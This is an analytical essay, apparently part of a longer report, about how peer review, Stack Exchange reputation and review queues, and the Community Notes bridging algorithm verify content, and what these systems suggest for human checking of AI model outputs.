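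When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, so a second run of the review would have replaced about half the accepted papers. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time. This rate is lower because both committees rejected most papers, so it doesn't show that rejections were more trustworthy. In both cases, the committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have if they had accepted the same share of papers at random.

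The figures are approximate. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the share of splits would be 27%. But some authors replied only to the reviewers who had given them higher scores, which may have made the two verdicts differ more often. The smaller 2014 experiment gave similar results, with splits on 26% of papers.

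Much of the disagreement was about how good a paper was, with no error in dispute. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in 7%. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Better reviewers would not remove this disagreement, because the experts were judging papers on different qualities.

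In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organizers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them. Those four were about 1% of the 302 papers that at least one committee wanted to accept. The real share of papers with fatal flaws may be higher, since both committees could have missed the same flaw.

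Reviewers were much less consistent in flagging ethical problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A company that asks experts to mark "harmful" model outputs without defining harm should expect similar disagreement.

### What one expert's verdict is worth

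Each NeurIPS verdict combined several reviews, so a single expert would probably be less consistent. A second verdict helps, but the result depends heavily on the rule for combining the two. NeurIPS would have accepted 99 of the 882 papers if it had required both committees to approve, and 302 if approval from either had been enough. Scholarpedia requires two approvals and gives every invited reviewer a veto, but authors can make this strict rule easier to satisfy by inviting reviewers who are likely to approve.

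Experts also seem to agree more easily that work is acceptable than that it is outstanding. If the conference had accepted only the papers that committees picked for special presentations, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. That is only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for the ordinary decisions. This difference is a reason to ask people who approve model outputs specific questions, such as whether the calculation is right and whether the source supports the claim, and to collect opinions on overall quality separately. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that conferences could similarly review papers for technical correctness and leave readers to judge their importance.

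The review took four months and involved more than 9,000 unpaid people. In the final eight weeks, authors answered criticisms, reviewers discussed the papers and some changed their scores, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. The discussions may have had other benefits, such as clearing up misunderstandings.

NeurIPS reviewers judge new research, which is harder than checking a chatbot's statement about tax deadlines, so these figures are not error rates for approving model outputs. The reviewers also did not sign their reviews. Signing might make reviewers more careful or more reluctant to offend, but the experiment did not test this. AI developers could measure their own experts' consistency by sending a random tenth of the outputs to a second expert who does not know about the first. For NeurIPS, this added about 10% to the workload.

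### When to make a model's output wait for a signature

Expert approval before use is easier to justify when errors could do serious harm or when many people will read each answer. Niwa and colleagues spent about $85 checking an average chatbot answer. Suppose 2% of answers on a subject contain an error that could do real harm, and an expert catches half of these. Checking 100 answers would then cost roughly $8,500 and stop one harmful error. That may be worth paying for answers about drug doses, but not for film recommendations. If 1,000 people will read each approved answer, the cost falls to $8.50 for each person spared a harmful error.

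Expert approval therefore suits outputs that many people will reuse and that aren't needed urgently, such as a hospital's standard advice on a medicine, the answer key for a test of AI models, or the example answers developers use to train them.

An expert's signature matters more on a model's work than on a scholar's. The author of a Scholarpedia article has a reason to be careful before any reviewer sees it, because they lose standing if it turns out to be wrong. A model has no standing to lose, so the expert who signs its work may be the only one with a reputation at stake. The signature also gives readers someone to ask when they find a mistake. But the expert should state what they checked, because "approved" could mean anything from a quick read to an afternoon spent checking the sources.

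Someone also has to keep reviewing edits after publication. Suppose the curator of a mathematics article has retired and no longer answers messages. If a prankster changes a correct plus sign to a minus sign, readers never see the change. But if the published equation was wrong from the start, a reader's correction stays hidden too, and everyone keeps seeing the error under an expert's name. The system treats both edits the same way because only someone who understands the equation can tell which is right.

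AI developers can easily end up in this position. The researchers who wrote a test's answer key move to another company, users report wrong answers, and nobody has the authority to correct the key, which other teams keep using to score models. Izhikevich's deadline for curators is a good precaution, provided somebody has named a successor in advance. Developers could also let approvals expire, so that readers can see when nobody has checked an answer for two years. They could also display unresolved corrections next to the approved text. Readers would see some bad corrections, but they would know that someone had raised a doubt.

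## What do Stack Exchange's reputation points and review queues add?

Scholarpedia picks its reviewers based on their careers, while Stack Exchange users earn similar powers by writing questions and answers that other users like. The network started in 2008 with Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, where nobody needs a degree or an invitation to earn the power to delete other people's posts.

### How users earn their powers

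A new user starts with one reputation point. Under the site's long-standing rules, each upvote on a question or answer earns its author 10 points, and each downvote takes away 2. The author of an answer gets another 15 if the asker accepts it. The table shows the main powers that points unlock on Stack Overflow, according to a guide on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network itself. The last column gives the number of upvotes a new user would need to unlock each power from upvotes alone.

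| Points | Power | Upvotes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Vote up, flag posts | 2 |
| 50 | Comment on any post | 5 |
| 125 | Vote down | 13 |
| 500 | Review newcomers' first posts and late answers | 50 |
| 2,000 | Edit anyone's post without approval, review suggested edits | 200 |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions | 300 |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts, vote to delete closed questions | 1,000 |
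| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores | 2,000 |

Newer sites in the network have lower thresholds because few people there have had time to collect points. In November 2025, Stack Overflow announced that all users would get "free votes", so that newcomers could start voting before they reached 15 or 125 points (Stack Overflow, 2025).

The company had reasons to make people wait. Stack Overflow's *Improved reviewing* (2011), published when the company built its first review section, reported that users with fewer than 10 points wrote 11% of the content but attracted more than 44% of the flags (user reports of a problem). Relative to how much they wrote, these newcomers drew about six times as many flags as everyone else. Some of that gap may have arisen because people scrutinized unfamiliar names more closely.

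Points measure how much people liked a user's posts, not how well the user reviews. Someone who wrote a very popular answer about a text editor in 2010 may have earned enough points from it to close questions about databases today. Users with 200 points on one site also get a bonus of 100 on any other site they join, so they can immediately vote up answers on a subject they may know nothing about. A company auditing model outputs could avoid this by basing reviewers' powers in each subject on how accurately they have reviewed in that subject.

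### One post in the queue

A newcomer who gets the same error message that someone asked about in 2019 might type "Did you ever fix this?" into the answer box. The software puts the post in a review queue because it is one of the newcomer's first answers. Stack Overflow's *What are review queues?* describes other queues for late answers, suggested edits, questions that someone has voted to close, and posts that users have flagged or an automated system has scored as low quality.

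A reviewer sees one post at a time and picks from a short list of actions. Here the reviewer would probably flag the post as not being an answer, which can send it to the low-quality queue, where reviewers can recommend deletion. If enough of them do, the software deletes an answer with a score of zero or less but sends one with a positive score to the moderators, according to the network's guide *What are the review queues and how do they work?* A few reviewers therefore can't remove an answer that voters like without a moderator seeing it.

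The number of people who must agree depends on the decision. Closing a question on Stack Overflow took five votes until 2019 and has taken three since. If the author edits the question within 70 days of closure, it enters another queue, where reviewers can vote to reopen it.

Users elect moderators, who can overrule these votes. A moderator can close or reopen a question alone. A single spam flag from a moderator also deletes a post, whereas it takes four from ordinary users, according to Meta Stack Exchange's guide to review audits.

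### Testing the reviewers

The audits, which are review tasks with a known answer, are the most useful part of the system for anyone checking AI. The network began mixing them into the queues because some users were approving every post without reading it. A bad item is usually a post the community has already deleted as spam or very low quality, and a good one has many upvotes and no downvotes. For suggested edits, the software makes a fake by inserting random words that may look sensible at first glance. It also hides the post's real score and author so that the reviewer has to read the text.

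Reviewers who pass get a thank-you, and those who fail get a warning and some advice. A reviewer who fails several times in a short period can lose access to the queues for a few days or longer. Moderators can see each reviewer's record and shorten or lift the suspension.

How quickly this catches a careless reviewer depends on the share of tasks that are audit items. Suppose one task in 20 is an audit item and half of those are bad posts. Someone who approves everything would fail once in 40 tasks on average, and would have reviewed about 120 posts by the third failure. If one task in five were an audit item, the third failure would come after about 30 posts, but honest reviewers would spend a fifth of their time on posts that other people had already judged.

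The known answers can also be wrong, because the software takes them from earlier votes and deletions. A reviewer who rejects an off-topic question that many visitors liked will fail the audit, despite reading it more carefully than the voters did. Users can dispute such cases on the site's discussion pages. An AI developer that relied on popular answers would suspend reviewers for noticing problems that most voters had missed. It would do better to ask experts for audit items, for example by having them insert a known error into a correct answer.

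### Three signals that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks how to remove duplicate lines from a file. They try the first answer on a small file, find that it works, and accept it. Two years later another user posts a method that also works on huge files, and it gets 300 upvotes. A third person posts an answer that destroys the file if a line is blank. Reviewers leave it alone because it is a genuine attempt to answer the question.

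The accepted answer worked at least once, for an asker who didn't know the solution. Upvotes come from many readers. Some have run the code, but others just liked the explanation, and groups of users can trade votes. Reviewers mostly judge whether a post belongs on the site. They are supposed to leave wrong answers to the voters, so an approved answer may still be wrong. Moderators can delete an answer, but they can't accept a different one on the asker's behalf.

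Stack Overflow reduced the weight it gave to acceptance in 2021, when it stopped placing the accepted answer above answers with more votes. Developers who turn votes into preference data should also keep the three signals separate, because a model trained to treat all three as signs of a "good answer" would learn from the code that destroys files.

### Answers that looked right

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week Stack Overflow's moderators had temporarily banned answers written with it. The moderators said these answers "have a high rate of being incorrect" (*AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow*, 2022). The answers also looked good, and people could produce them without knowing anything about the subject. As with AI-written Wikipedia articles, checking them took far longer than producing them.

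The site's rules made this worse. Points gave people a reason to post as many answers as they could. A fluent wrong answer gets through the review queues because it is plainly an attempt to answer. Only voters were supposed to catch the error, and they could easily miss it unless they ran the code. The moderators' announcement gained 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, a record for the network's discussion pages according to Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*.

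Later research supported the moderators. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University put 517 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They also showed answers to 12 programmers, who overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, and today's coding agents can often run their code before returning it. The 52% figure is therefore out of date, but people may still tend to trust a well-written answer.

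The ban's effects are harder to determine. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a Reddit forum for programmers. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex than those on Reddit and drew more upvotes, but users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. The ban came only days after ChatGPT's release, so some of this drop may be due to programmers taking their questions to the chatbot instead.

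Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied bans across the whole network. They found that bans increased the number of questions but reduced the share that got a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so we can learn little from them about Stack Overflow. Neither study shows that a ban made answers more accurate, because an asker may be satisfied with a wrong answer, and voters may upvote one.

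### The moderators' strike

In 2023 the company told moderators that they could no longer remove posts just because they suspected AI had written them. It argued that AI detectors were leading to too many false accusations. Such accusations are a real danger, as they are on Wikipedia. But a Stack Overflow moderator posting as user162327 replied that moderators had known within about two weeks that detectors were unreliable and had not relied on them. The moderator also wrote that the company's private instructions were stricter than its public ones and in effect forbade removing AI content by any method.

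Many moderators went on strike in June. In an open letter, reported by The Decoder, they complained that they could act against AI content only in "exceedingly narrow circumstances" and that communities had lost the freedom to set their own policies. Scholtz and colleagues count 125 moderators among the signatories. The strikers stopped closing posts and handling flags, and the researchers found noticeably fewer closed questions and a backlog of flags during those months.

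The strike ended on 2 August 2023, with an agreement that restored some of the moderators' power to remove suspected AI posts. The company's original decision had left the ban in place but stopped moderators from enforcing it in most cases. Scholtz and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ban, and it had much the same effect.

The ban still appears to stand in 2026. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that it remained in force on Stack Overflow while the company tried AI answers on three smaller sites. According to Stack Overflow's help page, users expect answers from people, and anyone who wanted an AI's answer could already have asked for one. In the trial, an AI-written answer stayed hidden until a user with at least 50 points approved it. That threshold is low, since five upvotes are enough to reach it, while editing another person's answer without approval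 takes 2,000 points.

### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

Anyone can query Stack Exchange's database, which provides a first-hand record of Stack Overflow's decline. People asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. In September 2026 they asked 969, according to query results in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (PPC Land, 2026) reports from the same database that the yearly total fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025. The counts leave out deleted questions and change a little each time somebody runs the query. By late October, the figure for July 2026 had dropped from 1,442 to 1,175.

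Some people blame strict moderation for Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, long before chatbots could answer programming questions. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Others blame AI. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer who used to visit the site ten times a day, said in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) that people had always complained about closed questions but used the site anyway.

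The speed of the fall suggests that AI is the main cause. The number of questions fell by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022, and by about 57% a year between 2022 and 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as they did. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

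However, Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing the whole drop after 2022 to AI, because the strike and the changes in AI policy came in the same period. The two explanations also work together, since programmers who had put up with brusque treatment because they had nowhere better to ask could now get an answer from a chatbot in seconds, without having their question closed as a duplicate.

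The company, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replies that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while developers also reported asking harder questions and coming to verify AI answers. But very few questions remain, even if most of them are hard.

### When newcomers stop coming

A shrinking site has fewer posts to review, so the queues may stay manageable for a while. Points do not expire, so thousands of long-time users still have the power to edit posts and close questions. But hardly anyone can join them. A newcomer needs the equivalent of 200 upvotes to edit freely, and with about 32 new questions a day, there is little to answer and few people to vote. Scholarpedia had the same problem, because its curators held powers they might no longer use and nobody was in line to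 inherit them.

Researchers disagree about who is leaving Stack Exchange. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, with little change among committed regulars. But Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were leaving at a rising rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The studies covered different people and periods, so both may be right. A site without newcomers runs out of reviewers slowly, or much faster if experts leave too.

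The archive also needs these people. It holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, many about software that has since changed. Someone has to try an old answer, find that it no longer works and say so. Otherwise the answer keeps the high score it earned ten years ago, and AI developers may go on training models on it. Cornelißen points out that public answers about new software are also becoming scarce, and that nobody knows whether models can make up for this with documentation and code alone.

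Some contributors also turned against the site when the company licensed their work to AI developers. After the company announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, users reported deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish, and Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in moderators restoring earlier versions. One user complained about the Google partnership: "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". An AI company that relies on volunteers to check its outputs should expect the same resentment, and should keep old versions of their work in case of sabotage.

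The company has tried to attract people by relaxing its rules. Early in 2026 it opened its public chat rooms to all registered users, who had previously needed 20 points (Stack Overflow, 2026). In February it let everyone ask for opinions and recommendations, questions that reviewers used to close (Stack Overflow, 2026). These changes may bring back some conversation, but a recommendation is harder to check than a piece of code.

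In June 2026, Stack Overflow launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate site where AI coding agents share problems and solutions (Stack Overflow, 2026). Agents are instructed to show each draft to the person in charge of them before publishing it. Agents and people then try the published solutions and report what worked. They earn reputation for this checking but not for writing posts. A report from someone who ran the code is better evidence than an upvote from someone who read it. The approval before publication is a weaker check, because many people who direct coding agents can't read the code themselves. Reports from several agents are also weaker evidence if the agents all run on the same model, since they may share its mistakes.

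## How does Community Notes find agreement in a divided crowd?

Community Notes on X gives the most credit to notes that people on opposite sides both find helpful, whereas on Stack Exchange every upvote raises an answer, whoever casts it. X, then called Twitter, started planning Community Notes in late 2019. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team that built it, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that company staff and professional fact-checkers often took days to check a claim. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading.

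### From draft to display

Suppose a post shows a video of an explosion and says it happened this morning. A contributor recognizes the footage, writes a note saying it is two years old, and links to a news report from the time. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and readers of the post do not see it yet.

Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, without knowing who wrote it. The 2021 pilot showed authors' names, but contributors did not want to put their names to a correction of a president's post. The team also came to think that a note should persuade people by its sources. Scholarpedia, by contrast, asks readers to trust an article partly because a named expert vouches for it.

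X displays the note once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. A program recalculates the scores about every hour. When a note passes, X waits another 30 to 60 minutes, then shows it under the post and notifies people who have already engaged with the post. If the note is about the video itself, X can also attach it to other posts that contain the same video.

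Ratings keep coming in after that. As *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, a displayed note can fall back to "Needs More Ratings" or to "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and then it disappears from the post. A note's status locks two weeks after it was written.

Baxter and colleagues say that X has no button for promoting or hiding an individual note, and steps in only if a note breaks the platform's rules. Outsiders can check much of this, because X publishes its scoring code and releases the notes and ratings every day. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that an independent run of the scoring gave the same status as X for 99.8% of notes.

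### Two camps and one score

The scoring program has no information about anyone's politics. It looks only at how people have rated notes in the past, and if two contributors keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, it places them on opposite sides. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core model, which predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

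A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, μ, is the general level of ratings across the program. The second, i_u, is how much more or less generous this rater is than other people.

The last term multiplies f_u, the rater's position on a line between two camps, by f_n, the note's position on the same line. If both are positive or both are negative, their product is positive, and the model predicts that the rater will like the note. If the signs differ, it predicts that the rater will dislike it.

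The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. It measures how much better people rate the note than their generosity and their side would predict. The core model publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes a few other tests. The program estimates about nine million of these numbers together, using about 1.5 million people's ratings of three million notes. It looks for the values that make its predictions closest to the real ratings.

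An example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose 1,000 contributors rate two notes. The larger camp has 900 people with f_u = 1, and the smaller camp has 100 people with f_u = −1. For simplicity, μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" in the larger camp | 900 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| "Helpful" in the smaller camp | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
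| "Helpful" overall | 90% | 80% |
| f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model has to predict a rating of 1 in the larger camp and 0 in the smaller one, so 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0. Adding the equations gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. The model therefore attributes most of the enthusiasm for note A to loyalty to a side. Both camps like note B equally, so the last term is 0 and all the extra approval goes into i_n.

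Note B passes and note A fails. A majority vote would have published both and ranked A higher. The 2021 pilot had no bridging and required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, so it would have published A and rejected B. The larger camp could not get note A published by recruiting more members. If the camps had 990 and 10 members, A's score would still be about 0.2.

### Why a good note may wait forever

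The model also includes a penalty that pulls every term toward zero. It is five times as strong for i_n as for f_n, so when the model could explain approval either as helpfulness or as loyalty, it leans toward loyalty. The penalty also makes a handful of ratings count for little. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that are neither for nor against the note:

i_n = r̄·k/(k + 8.97)

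Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is their average after subtracting what the raters' generosity and side would predict. A note with an r̄ of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40. It needs 18 ratings if r̄ is 0.6, 36 if r̄ is 0.5, and 72 if r̄ is 0.45. If r̄ is exactly 0.40, no number of ratings is enough.

Waiting for more ratings makes sense because the first five may come from the note writer's friends, but for many notes those extra ratings never arrive. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 178,783 unpublished notes that already had a high enough average and needed only more ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings that counted after their first day, and 69% none after their third.

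Under this formula, a helpful rating can lower a note's score. A note with 36 ratings and an r̄ of 0.5 scores 18/44.97, or 0.400, which is just above the threshold. Suppose a contributor who likes almost everything then rates it helpful. The model predicted a rating of 0.8 from this person, so the new rating adds only 0.2 to the numerator but 1 to the denominator. The score drops to 18.2/45.97, or 0.396, which is below the threshold.

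In November 2025, X added a second way to publish notes, alongside the core model. This new model, the Gaussian scorer, can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them.

### Asking people who did not choose the note

Contributors mostly rate notes on posts that turned up in their feeds, so many of them already have opinions about the subject. To reduce this bias, Community Notes occasionally shows people notes at random, which gives it something close to a random sample of raters. It labels these ratings "population_sampled" in the public data.

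Laprevotte used these ratings to grade the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026. Of the ratings that weren't middling, 90.8% were "helpful". That is reassuring, but the figure is probably a little too high, because X also uses these ratings in its own scoring, so they helped to decide which notes it published. The ratings also measure approval, and a random group of people can approve of a note that is wrong.

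AI developers have a similar problem with the thumbs-up buttons in their chatbots, since only some users press them. They could send a few hundred outputs to randomly chosen raters and compare their ratings with the users'. If the two groups disagreed badly, the developers would know not to rely on the button.

### Few notes, and often late

X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte examined, or 10.7%. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites 8.3% for the notes that contributors proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025. The Board reviews the content decisions of Meta, which has built its own version of Community Notes from X's published code. Meta reported in September 2025 that it was publishing about 6% of notes.

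A low share isn't a failure in itself, since, as Baxter and colleagues point out, many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written and ought to stay hidden. But the system also hides many good notes. The Board cites a study of misleading posts on X that had accurate proposed notes. For 74% of those posts, X never showed the note to users.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024, and warns that note writers may give up if nobody ever sees their work. Raters are scarcer than writers. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but the number of ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. AI note writers, which X has allowed since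 July 2025, increase the number of notes but not the number of raters.

Ratings are also unevenly spread. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) shows that contributors concentrate on a small share of the content, so many notes may never get ratings from enough people, or from enough different kinds of people. Wikipedia has the same problem with pages that nobody watches.

Notes that do succeed often arrive late. They take 21.7 hours on average to go from draft to helpful status, though the median is only 6.2 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The post has been up for longer than that, because someone first had to notice it and write the note. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note, and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict. Raters never reach a verdict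 on 87.9% of those health notes. The Board cites two studies with average delays of 26 hours and 65.7 hours. Such averages are high partly because a minority of notes take days.

### What a note does to a post

The best evidence on whether notes work comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. Because popular posts are more likely to get a note, the researchers compared each post that got one with a blend of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the blend so that its views, likes, replies and reposts had grown at the same pace as the real post's until the note went up, and they took any later gap as the note's effect.

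After a note appeared, people reposted the post 46.1% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%, because most of the reposting had already happened. The difference between fast and slow notes is large:

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
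| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

After the slowest notes, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies grew 27% more, so these notes may even have drawn attention to posts that people had forgotten. Slaughter and colleagues warn that posts with fast notes may differ from the others in ways that also affect the result. But some of the pattern arises simply because a note cannot prevent reposts that people have already made.

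Notes had less effect on how many people saw a post. Views fell by 13.5% after the note appeared and by 5.5% overall, but anyone who saw the post after that also saw the correction. Authors were also 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose note stayed hidden from ordinary users, according to research reported by the University of Rochester.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* looked at misleading posts in general and found no evidence that launching the program had reduced engagement with them. Both results can be right, because a note makes a real difference to engagement with a post if it appears in time, but most misleading posts probably get a note too late or not at all. Slaughter and colleagues could not say how many, because nobody has a list of all the misleading posts on X.

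X has probably sped up Community Notes since 2023. In their 2024 interview, Baxter and colleagues said that the program used to update scores only every three to five hours, and that they were reducing this to minutes. But faster computing doesn't shorten the wait for people to rate a note.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes getting more out of existing ratings by using past decisions much as courts use precedent. If X once published a note because of certain ratings, it should also publish a new note whose ratings are at least as good in every respect.

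The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each camp. These are the strength of the camp's support, the strength of its opposition, how many of its members rated the note, and how many of those raters sit far out on the line between the camps. A new note has to meet four conditions:

- It equals or beats at least five published notes on all eight measures.
- No note that raters judged unhelpful equals or beats it on all eight.
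- Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet the other three conditions if one more person, from either camp, rated it as harshly as the rule allows.

Under this rule, an extra approving rating can never count against a note, although it can in the core model. A note also does not need more total support just because more people have rated it.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public data on the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote in the months after 10 November 2025. Notes written before that date served as precedents. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, including about three-quarters of those X published and 35,945 that X did not. If X kept its own system and added these 35,945, the share of notes it published would rise from 10.7% to 14.9%.

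When X's system and the rule both published a note, the rule published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Judging by the repost figures, saving an hour on a typical note would change little. The gain was much larger for slow notes, with the slowest tenth taking at least 35.6 hours under X's system, compared with 18.5 under the rule.

The random sample of raters found the extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, close to the 86.5% for notes that only X published but below the 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Part of the gap comes from notes that looked good early and then attracted criticism. If X rechecked the extra notes until their status locked, 22,351 would remain, and the raters found those helpful 91.0% of the time. The rule also makes it harder for a hostile group to suppress a note and easier for a friendly group to promote one.

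A replay cannot show how people would have rated the extra notes once they were public. The rule also depends on X's earlier decisions being sound. If X had published five poorly supported notes by mistake, the rule could let through any number of notes with equally poor support.

An AI developer could use the same method to approve outputs with fewer ratings, and could name the five earlier cases behind each approval. From those cases, an auditor could learn only that people had liked this output at least as much as the earlier ones. The cases might be about unrelated subjects, so they would not help the auditor decide whether the output was true.

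### When agreement leaves someone out

In March 2026 the Oversight Board answered Meta's question about which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta had given the Board limited data, so the Board relied mostly on research about X. Its opinion is better read as a warning about the design than as a test of Meta's version.

The Board considered delays most worrying in emergencies. It cited an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information on X during the 2024 Southport riots in Britain. The accounts posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note. The Board advised Meta not to introduce the program in countries going through a crisis or a long conflict.

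It also pointed out that notes depend on other people's research. Contributors have to link to a source, and fact-checking organizations are among the sources they cite most. Meta ended its American fact-checking program when it brought in Community Notes. If fact-checkers lose funding and publish less, contributors will have less to cite, and the problem will be worse in countries with few independent news outlets.

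The Board's other concerns are about the bridging formula, which represents disagreement as a single line with two ends. The program finds the line that best explains the ratings, which may not be the division that matters most. One expert told the Board that in a country split between liberals and conservatives, contributors might rate notes mainly by whether they support a particular soccer star. The program would then reward agreement between his fans and his critics.

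Minorities can suffer most from this. Suppose a country has two large camps with 450 raters each and a minority with 100 raters in the middle of the line. Someone writes a false note about the minority, and 80% of raters in each large camp call it helpful because both camps share the same prejudice. Everyone in the minority calls it unhelpful. The two camps agree, so f_n is 0. Overall, 72% of raters approve, so with the same baseline of 0.3 as before, i_n is about 0.42 and the note passes.

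In the earlier example, 100 objectors out of 1,000 stopped note A, even though everyone else approved of it. Here 100 objectors can't stop a note with less support. The formula protects a small group only if the group sits at one end of the line. If the line measures something else, the majority outvotes its members.

The Board called this risk plausible but had little direct evidence of it, mainly examples from India that a group of South Asian organizations submitted. Experts told the Board that a program could use several lines of division at once. That would help, but the program would need ratings from people on both sides of each division, and many notes already get too few raters for one.

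Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, says that the company has begun testing in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but Meta is not yet publishing notes. The page also says that publication "does not rely on majority rule". Neither of the two camps can get a note published just by outnumbering the other, but this does little to protect a minority that both camps dislike.

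### The case for corrections that both sides accept

Supporters reply that a correction is useful only if people believe it. Baxter and colleagues argue that a correct note that half the audience finds unfair may inform nobody and may lower trust in other notes. In their early tests, people from across the political spectrum appreciated notes on posts by people they generally liked. They also cite research in which people trusted notes explaining the problem more than they trusted simple misinformation labels. Baxter's team has an obvious interest in this argument, but some outside evidence supports it.

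Slaughter and colleagues found that after a note appeared, reposts fell by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and by 41.8% for left-leaning posts. They had expected notes to work less well on right-leaning posts, because earlier research had found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful. The result shows that conservatives did not ignore the notes, but the study did not compare notes with labels from an authority, so it can't show that a label would have done worse.

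This method keeps a true note hidden for as long as one side rejects it. Baxter and colleagues say the vast majority of notes that people see are about highly controversial subjects. But in research the Board received, about half the notes were on lighter topics such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. These claims could both be true if political notes are a minority of the notes but get most of the views.

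Bridging therefore works well for choosing which corrections to show a divided audience, but less well for deciding what is true. If nobody can write a note that both camps accept on a post about vaccine safety, readers see no note, and some will take that to mean the post is accurate.

### What would count as a side among people who rate AI?

A developer who used the same formula on ratings of model outputs could not choose the sides, because the formula would base them on whatever divided the raters most. That might have little to do with politics, since people also disagree about how long or how warm in tone an answer should be. If length divided the raters most, answers that were acceptable to people on both sides of that disagreement would score high, and the formula would do nothing to prevent political bias.

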